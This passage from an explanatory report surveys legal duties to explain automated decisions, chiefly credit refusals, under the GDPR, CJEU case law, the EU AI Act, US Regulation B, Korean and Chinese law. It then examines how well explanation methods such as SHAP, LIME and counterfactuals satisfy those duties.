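| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which records the lender used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | What the lender did to avoid biased decisions |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the model is |
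| Impact | How the lender considered the effects of its decisions on applicants |

Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals help mainly with the first row. The other rows depend on records, tests and named staff, which no explanation method can supply from a model's inputs and outputs. An organisation that followed the guidance would therefore need some research on explainable AI and a good deal of ordinary documentation.

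### Interpretability as a priority since 2025

The US government returned to the subject in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. By then, its main concern was large language models and other advanced systems. The plan states that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a specific output, and that this makes such models hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. DARPA made essentially the same argument in 2016 about an earlier generation of models.

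The plan recommended a technology development programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA would lead it together with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that tests advanced models. The plan also recommended prioritising these subjects in the next national plan for AI research. It specified no funding for either recommendation, so their effect depends on the agencies' budgets.

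In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million backed by public, private and charitable partners. It supports research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and acting as intended, and interpretability is one of several subjects it covers. The EU funds research on transparent AI through Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, usually as part of broader calls on trustworthy AI.

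Much of the work these newer programmes support is for developers and safety researchers who want to inspect a model before anyone relies on it, rather than for users like the analyst in DARPA's call. The programmes also tend to combine interpretability with control, security or trustworthiness in one budget, which makes public spending on explanation harder to measure than it was in 2018, when DARPA listed it separately.

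## What laws and regulators require

Laws can require an organisation to explain itself, while strategies and research budgets only encourage work on explanation. A lender that uses a model may have to give a refused applicant the reasons for the refusal, all its customers a general account of how it scores people, and a regulator a file on how it built and tested the model. A law can require one of these without the others, and much of the argument over European law has been about whether it requires reasons for individual decisions.

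### The provisions of the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how it processes personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but Article 22 does not list an explanation among these minimum safeguards.

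Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require controllers to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, along with the decisions' significance and likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person. Article 14 covers data from other sources and normally allows up to a month. Article 15 applies when the person asks for the information, and the controller usually has a month to answer.

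The word "explanation" appears in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) only in Recital 71, which lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among suitable safeguards for automated decisions. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but do not bind anyone by themselves.

A controller that violates these rights risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The person can also go to court and claim compensation.

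### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman started the dispute in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's input features relate to its predictions, which is hard to do for a deep neural network.

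Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied later that year that the GDPR contains no such right. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a particular decision. Legislators had removed an explicit right to an explanation of a particular decision from the binding articles and left it in a recital. They argued that the remaining articles did not restore it. Article 13 requires controllers to give notice before they make any decision, so the notice can only describe the system, and the same words in Article 15 should have the same meaning. On this reading, people have a right to general information about automated decisions, but not to the reasons for a decision about them.

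Selbst and Powles answered in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are so separate, because someone who knows how a system works and what data it used can often work out why it produced a given result. For example, an applicant who has the lender's credit formula and knows that D and L are both 1 can calculate the score of 80.

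The argument from timing is weakest for Article 15, because people can make a request under it after the decision. The argument from legislative history is stronger, because it is awkward to find a right in a text after legislators removed it.

Edwards and Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They saw some grounds in the GDPR for explanations of specific decisions, but thought that people with a complaint usually want someone to act on it. They suggested that outside auditors who test a system's inputs and outputs might help these people more than an explanation would. Nannini and colleagues also criticise the articles for not saying what type of explanation is required or how much is enough, which they think could lead people to believe they have a remedy when they don't.

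### SCHUFA: a score can be a decision

The first case on Article 22 to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

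The CJEU (2023) set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. Calculating a score therefore counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score.

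The Court's main practical argument was that any other answer would leave OQ with a right to information that nobody could fulfil. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the agency would not have to provide information about its logic, and the bank could not provide it because it generally doesn't have it.

The judgment also made Article 22 stricter than its wording suggests. The article's use of the word "right" could mean that it applies only if someone objects, but the CJEU held that it prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone complains. An agency needs one of the three exceptions to score people in this way. The referring court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one, and the CJEU left the question to that court.

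The ruling depends on how lenders use a score, but it doesn't establish what share of refusals must follow the score. A bank that gives real weight to other evidence could therefore argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court did not rule on how much information Article 15 requires, as AlgoSoc (2024) pointed out while the next case was pending.

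### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that indicated very good credit. It also told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her in the score, which did not explain the refusal.

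In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had violated Article 15. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city considered that the company had already told her enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. She went back to court, where an expert drew up a list of the minimum information she needed:

- the personal data that the company had used
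- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer. The Austrian court asked the CJEU whether Article 15 required that much disclosure.

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely ended the academic dispute. It held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached for them. The Court relied on Recital 71 and on the article's purpose, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The ruling is close to Selbst and Powles's argument and rejects the view that Article 15 requires only general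 information about the system.

The person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The controller must present it concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data the system used and how.

Sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The controller therefore can't simply send the expert's list, which centres on the formula. It must explain even a complex model. A lender using the four-term credit formula might have a better case for disclosing it, since the Court was referring to complex formulas, but would still have to make the formula clear to the applicant.

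The Court said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan applicant, such a counterfactual might be that the lender would have approved the loan without the high debt. The Court offered counterfactuals as one option for this kind of profiling and did not require them.

If the Austrian court finds that the actual assessment differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK, the company has to explain the difference. Describing a calculation it did not use would not satisfy this duty.

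**Trade secrets.** A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. CK may still be refused the exact weights, but the company can no longer make that decision alone.

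The CJEU interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment in CK's favour. Unless companies comply without a lawsuit, a right that takes this long to enforce is of little use to most people who lose a €10 contract.

French law is more explicit about decisions by public bodies. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a citizen can ask how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and where they came from, what operations it performed, and which parameters it applied to the citizen's case and, where appropriate, their weights. This right also applies when an algorithm only assisted an official, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the official really makes the decision.

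### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider bill on digital rules. The new text would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use.

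The proposal would not by itself abolish the right that the CJEU found in Article 15. It is also separate from the amendments to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amended Act keeps the rule that it does not affect the GDPR, so any change to Article 22 depends on the proposal. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already amended its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

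### Three explanation duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out what providers of high-risk systems owe deployers. A system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions covering its capabilities and limits. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that provide information to help explain the output. A bank that buys a credit model could use Article 13 to demand usable documentation from the vendor, but a loan applicant could not.

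Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or disregard that output. They should also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Explanation methods may help, but the article does not prescribe a particular kind of explanation.

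Only Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone subject to a deployer's decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
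- the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Other EU or national law may create exceptions to Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, already provides it for fully automated loan refusals. Article 86 matters most where a loan officer reads the model's score and then makes a real decision, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply.

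### How the wording changed

The final Act gives affected people more than the Commission first proposed and less than the European Parliament wanted. Nannini and colleagues describe the original Article 13, which required sufficient transparency and understandable instructions for users, the draft's word for deployers. The main versions of the explanation duties compare as follows:

| Version | What deployers should be able to do | What affected people could obtain |
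|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | No right to an explanation |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Also know in general how the system works and what data it processes, so that they can explain its decisions | The system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data |
| Final Act, 2024 | Interpret the output and use it appropriately | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

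Parliament's version of the Act required the provider to supply what the deployer would need for its explanation to the affected person. The final Act dropped this requirement, so a bank may have to give an applicant an explanation under Article 86, while its vendor only has to give the bank enough to interpret and use the output.

The change from "main parameters" and "related input data" to "main elements" also gives deployers more discretion over what to explain. If the model had influenced a loan officer's decision, Parliament's wording would have favoured disclosing the applicant's debt and late payment as inputs. Under the final wording, the bank might argue that the main elements were a high risk score and the officer's agreement with it. The applicant could reply that this explanation is neither clear nor meaningful, but would have to rely on those general words.

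Parliament also wanted to cover decisions that people considered harmful to their "socio-economic well-being". A loan refusal would easily have fitted that description. Under the final text, refused borrowers have to present the harm as one to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example as discrimination.

### The new dates and Article 86

The Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An EU amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 13 and 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU attributed the postponement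 to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Before the Omnibus, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, the general date for the Act. That date still formally applies. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments leave the dates of other obligations unchanged.

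Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but this right is hard to apply while the rules that define those systems are postponed. One reading is that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and anyone can check whether credit scoring is on it. The other is that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, when the classification rule in Article 6 begins to apply.

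Article 111, the transitional rule, favours the second reading in practice. It covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the Chapter III duties apply. The Act as a whole applies to operators of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model in use today from Article 86, since all of them predate December 2027. An unchanged private-sector model would stay exempt after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

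The article containing the transitional rule makes no exception for Article 86, so a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR wherever it applies. The applicant could still argue that the rule exists to spare companies from redesigning their systems, and that explaining a decision requires no redesign. The recital on the rule gives this argument some support, because it focuses on design and certification.

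The penalties for breaching Article 86 are also less certain than those for breaching the main duties. The Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the provider and deployer duties it lists, including those in Article 13. Article 86 is not on the list, so member states set the penalties under their general duty to punish any infringement. The European Union's amendments make an exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, by letting the Office impose fines of a similar size for breaches of any applicable provision.

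### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Congress amended it in 1976 to require creditors to give reasons for adverse decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Act, applies this requirement whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the assessment. The US rule therefore avoids the European argument over which decisions count as solely automated.

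A creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The statement must give the principal reasons. Under Regulation B, a creditor can't simply say that the refusal followed its internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender in the running example therefore can't just report a score of 80, but it could list high debt and a late payment.

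Creditors usually choose their reasons for denying credit from a standard list, in which each reason has a numeric code. One reason is that balances on credit cards are too high compared with the credit limits. The official interpretation of Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the creditor can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

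If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. In its interpretation, the regulator suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The reasons are then the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The lender can use another method if it produces substantially similar results. In effect, these averages are baselines for comparison, which the general theory of feature attribution doesn't specify.

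The duty is narrower than the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An American applicant learns which factors mattered most, but not how the system used the data or what change would have reversed the decision. The duty is also easier to enforce because it has a fixed deadline, a usual format and an established interpretation. An applicant can sue for actual damages and, except against a public body, for punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, punitive damages can reach $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. Federal agencies can also enforce the law.

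Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, deals with the gap that arose in the SCHUFA case. A lender that refuses credit because of information from a credit agency must name the agency. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it.

In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents on consumer finance. Lenders still have to give specific reasons for refusing credit, because withdrawing guidance can't repeal a regulation or a statute.

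### Documentation for bank supervisors

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors, who care whether a faulty model could cause losses or lead a bank to break the law. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It was still the main US text behind internal audits of this kind when financial firms described theirs to Bhatt and colleagues.

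The guidance covered a model's development, validation and use. It called for "effective challenge", meaning critical examination by informed people who have no stake in the model and enough influence to get it changed. It also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its main assumptions. For a credit model, that would include why the developers chose its inputs and how it performed on past loans.

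The guidance was not intended for borrowers. It did not have the force of law or a fixed penalty, but banks had a strong reason to comply because supervisors could criticise weak practices during examinations. It did not require a particular explanation method. A validator might use Shapley values to check whether a model relied on sensible features, or might use stress tests and a comparison with a simpler model.

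In October 2025, the OCC clarified that smaller banks need not validate every model each year and can adapt their work to the risk. The law still requires banks to give reasons to applicants they refuse, regardless of how often they validate their models.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its category of "high-impact" AI includes systems for decisions such as hiring and loan screening. The Act sets out a general principle that people affected by an AI system should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

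Companies that develop high-impact AI systems or offer services based on them have more specific duties. They must tell users in advance that a product or service uses such AI. They must also prepare and carry out a plan for explaining, as far as technically possible, the result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data. Other duties cover risk management, human oversight and keeping records of what the company did.

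The Korean Act requires an explanation only as far as is technically possible, whereas in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the complexity of a model did not relieve the company of its duty to explain. A company that cannot explain its model well therefore has an argument under Korean law that it would not have in Austria.

The sanctions are also mild. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to give the advance notice, name a required domestic representative or obey an official order. A poor explanation can lead to a fine only if the company ignores an order to correct it. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines.

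Since March 2024, Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has allowed Koreans to ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision. They can also generally refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Organisations must publish their criteria and procedures for automated decisions.

### China

China's main rule on automated decisions about individuals is Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Organisations that use personal data to make such decisions must make the process transparent and the results fair, and they may not charge customers unreasonably different prices. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

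Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the binding Chinese article itself includes the right to an explanation. It does not specify what the explanation must include, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower should receive reasons, weights or a general description. Authorities can impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations of the law.

An organisation also has to assess the effects on people's rights before using personal data for automated decisions, and keep a record of the assessment for at least three years. Separate rules from March 2022 cover algorithms that recommend or rank content, products and services online. Companies have to tell users about the algorithm and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. If their service can influence public opinion or mobilise the public, they also have to register the algorithm with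 the authorities.

The Chinese rules serve both people who want to contest a decision and a state that wants to supervise what online platforms show. A borrower who is refused a loan gets little help from an algorithm's entry in a government register and still has to ask the lender for an explanation.

### Who receives what

| Law or guidance | Reasons for one decision | Information about the system | Documentation for an authority |
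|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request, the controller explains the procedure and the result of a solely automated decision | Notice of automated decision-making and its logic, when the controller obtains the data | Information the authority demands, including alleged trade secrets |
| French Digital Republic Act | On request, a public body gives the data, parameters and any weights applied to the person | The main characteristics of the processing, on request | Not part of this duty |
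| EU AI Act | The deployer explains the system's role and the decision's main elements (Article 86) | Providers instruct deployers (Article 13) | Technical documentation from the provider |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The creditor gives the principal reasons for a refusal, automatically or on request | None for applicants | Records of applications and notices |
| US model-risk guidance of 2011 | None | None for customers | Model documentation and validation records |
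| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies plan for explaining results and main criteria, as far as technically possible | Advance notice of high-impact AI and an outline of training data | Records of safety measures |
| Chinese rules | On request, if the decision has a major effect on the person | Basic principles of online recommendation algorithms | Impact assessments and, for some services, registration |

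## Whether explanation methods meet the legal requirements

These laws set out what people should receive but mostly let organisations choose how to produce it. Explanation methods can provide part of what the laws require. A feature attribution can give a refused loan applicant reasons, and a counterfactual can identify a change that would have led to approval, but neither can establish that the refusal was lawful. Lenders also have a lot of freedom in how they produce these explanations, which matters when a customer wants to challenge a decision.

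### Legal demands and the closest methods

| Legal demand | Closest method | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Feature attribution | A ranking of the factors in the score | Proof that the ranking is faithful to the model |
| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR, Article 15) | Transparent model, described in plain language | The real calculation | An equivalent for black boxes, since a surrogate only imitates them |
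| How different data would have changed the result (one option under Article 15) | Counterfactual | A change that reverses the decision | The procedure, and a reason for choosing this change over others |
| Help for deployers in interpreting the output (AI Act, Article 13) | Global explanation | The model's general behaviour | Its accuracy and limits, which come from tests and documentation |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Local explanation for the reviewer | Hints that the model relied on something odd | Evidence that the reviewer decides better |
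| The system's role and the decision's main elements (AI Act, Article 86) | Local explanation of the score | The main factors in the score | What the loan officer did with the score |
| Documentation and validation (bank supervisors) | Transparent model, or attributions for a black box | A check that the model uses sensible features | Data quality checks and stress tests |
| Equal treatment (anti-discrimination law) | None | Clues for an investigation | A comparison of decisions across groups |

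Explanation methods fit the legal requirements most closely for US credit refusals, because Regulation B requires little more than the most important factors and its official interpretation includes suggested ways to calculate them. Article 15 of the GDPR is harder to satisfy with a black-box model. The LIME-style surrogate for the refused applicant gives debt 33.3 points and the late payment 43.3, but neither number appears in the lender's formula, so a lender that presented these weights as its scoring procedure would misdescribe how it calculated the score.

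Explanations fall furthest short on equal treatment. Suppose the lender secretly refused men at 50 points and women at 40. A woman with only a late payment would be refused a loan that an otherwise identical man would get, and no explanation of her score would show why. An investigator could discover the different thresholds by comparing decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, cite legal scholars who think data protection law requires a justification of the decision, not just an account of how the computer reached it.

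### Coarse notions of explanation in policy

Part of the mismatch comes from the policies themselves. Nannini and colleagues collected documents dated 2018 or later from official EU, US and UK websites. They list 32 communications, reports and regulations (12 from the EU and ten each from the US and the UK) and cover technical standards separately. They excluded texts that used "explainability" to mean people's justifications of business conduct.

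They first looked for common themes in the policies, including related ideas such as transparency and trustworthiness. They then compared the policies with research on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics to find gaps. Their main finding is that "coarse notions and requirements for explanations" often inform policy. They suggest this is because governments mostly treat explanation as a tool for managing risk and because researchers have not agreed on what makes an explanation valid.

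Policies often do not specify who needs an explanation and for what purpose. Under some policies, organisations are expected to explain a system's capabilities and purpose as well as its decisions, while most research covers only the decisions. Much of that research is also about deep learning, although many organisations still use older kinds of model. Even where a suitable method exists, developers may not know how to apply it, and the people who receive the explanation may misread it or trust it too readily.

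Policy did not always include the detail found in research, even when the same agency produced both. NIST published two papers on explainability in 2021, one of them about the psychology of interpretation. Its 2023 framework for managing AI risks refers to these papers but, according to Nannini and colleagues, does not describe methods in detail or set specific requirements for different users.

They also warn that vague duties encourage companies to choose whichever explanation is easiest or most flattering. They recommend precise definitions, and rules that are flexible enough to keep up with research but specific enough to enforce. These aims conflict, because a rule that names a method will become outdated sooner than one that names a goal. The analysis predates the final AI Act and the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. That ruling made the GDPR's requirement considerably more precise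 but left the choice of method open.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model are in a cooperative context, since they all want the most informative explanation. A bank and an applicant it has refused are in an adversarial one, because the applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision and the bank would prefer an explanation that can't be contested.

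Their argument starts from the purposes of explanation in law, which are to build trust and let people act, for instance by contesting a decision or improving their chances next time. Both purposes require the explanation to be true. But a complicated black box usually has no single true reason for a decision, only several defensible summaries of what it did. The bank can therefore pick the summary that suits it, and an outsider will struggle to show that the choice was wrong.

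The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues use standard datasets to show how the method and the model affect the explanation, illustrate the effect of the reference data with an invented example, and cite other research on settings. When they applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction for one person, the results differed in which of the 12 inputs mattered most. Counterfactuals give the bank even more choice. In a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals under a common type of black box.

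Changing the model can also change the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for the same patient and the same prediction. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A bank could defend either model on its accuracy, so an examiner would have little basis for objecting if the bank chose the one with more convenient explanations.

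In the credit formula, the explanation depends heavily on the reference data. If the lender compares the refused applicant with people who have paid late but have little debt, the difference is 80 − 40 = 40 points, and the Shapley values assign all of it to debt. If the lender compares the applicant with people who have high debt but have always paid on time, the difference is 80 − 30 = 50 points, all assigned to the late payment. The lender can therefore remove either factor from the explanation by choosing the reference group, while reporting only correct numbers.

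This evidence shows that lenders could steer explanations, but not that they do. It is also stronger for some types of explanation than for others. A counterfactual is a claim about a particular model that can be checked, so a lender that invents one risks being caught. But the lender can still choose which true counterfactual to report. It could tell an applicant that having paid on time would have led to approval, which is true but useless because the applicant can't change the past, and not mention that paying off a current debt would also have worked.

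### How often common methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much popular attribution methods differ in practice. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

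Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the k most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose one method lists debt, late payment and income, and another lists late payment, debt and age. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is zero. Three of the other measures compare the signs of the features, signs and positions together, and the order of each pair of features. The fourth calculates the correlation between full rankings.

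They then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. Two were tables: the German credit data and records of 4,937 criminal defendants from COMPAS, a risk-scoring system used in US courts. The others were news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to deep networks.

Agreement between the methods varied widely. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored regions of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels was 0.001.

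Some of the higher figures overstate how well the methods agree. For the defendants, feature agreement compared the top five features out of only seven, so any two lists share at least three features and the measure can't fall below 0.6. Some of the low figures may exaggerate the problem, because the methods being compared measure different things. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients consistently disagreed, for example, whereas methods that measure similar things, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed well.

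The study also surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, who saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When the explanations conflicted, respondents often based their choice on a method's theory or how recent it was, or preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying in a legal setting because an explanation can match a loan officer's expectations without being faithful to the model.

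Krishna and colleagues found that 86% of responses described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, but this figure comes from only 14 people who had encountered the problem in their work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Later work supports the basic finding but interprets it differently. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because each follows from different assumptions. They give a median rank correlation for Krishna and colleagues' study, but agreement in that study ranged from near-perfect to none. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. That might reduce confusion for a bank, but two methods that agree can both be wrong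 about the model.

For a US lender, it matters less if explanation methods rank the factors differently than if they identify different factors, because the notice must give the principal reasons but not their exact weights. A lender that tried several methods could still choose among different lists, and this freedom worries Bordt and colleagues.

### Transparent models and their accuracy

One reply is to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 paper. Schwalbe and Finzel report that she based her argument on the right to explanation and on the effects of opaque models on society. Krishna and colleagues cite the same paper for the point that post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful enough to lose much of their usefulness. A transparent model avoids this problem because its calculation is the explanation.

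The usual objection is that transparent models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues did not set out to test this, but they report the accuracy of four models on new cases from their two tables of data:

| Model | Defendants | German loan applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

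Logistic regression, the only transparent model of the four, matched the best black box on the first dataset and came within one percentage point on the second, a difference of two applicants in a test set of only 200. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, which doctors could read and edit, also performed about as well as the best black boxes.

These results cover small tables with meaningful columns, which is the kind of data many lenders use. They provide little evidence about images or text, where deep networks dominate. Nannini and colleagues describe the conflict between accuracy and explainability as real but dependent on context. A bank that claims to need a black box for credit decisions could reasonably be asked to show how much accuracy it gains on its own data.

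Transparent models don't settle every legal question either. An applicant still needs the formula explained in plain language, and a formula everyone can read may still discriminate. Bordt and colleagues expect transparent models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests. The lender would still choose among several equally accurate formulas.

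### Fixed methods and independent testing

A regulator could instead fix the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. If every lender had to compare applicants with someone who has neither high debt nor a late payment, the Shapley values for the refused applicant would always be 30 and 40. The optional US method of comparing each applicant's points with an average is similar to such a rule.

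Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely correct settings. They accept that researchers have found principled ways to choose some settings, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood, and can rule out methods whose explanations barely change when the model does. Many plausible options remain, but a rule could fix one by convention, as accounting rules do, because its purpose would be to stop lenders from choosing case by case.

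Lenders required to use a fixed explanation method would still control the model. Some methods run the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. A developer can change the model's output for those combinations, which changes the explanations without changing the decision for any real applicant. Requiring lenders to disclose their choices, as Sarpong and Commey recommend for researchers, would be a weaker remedy than a fixed method but easier to introduce.

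Audits address lawfulness more directly. Bordt and colleagues describe two levels of access for an examiner. At the lower level, the examiner can submit any case and see the decision and its explanation. The higher level adds access to the source code and training data. They argue that even the lower level makes the lender's explanations redundant, because the examiner can test the decisions instead. For example, the examiner could submit the same applications with only the applicant's sex changed, or compare approval rates across groups using independent data.

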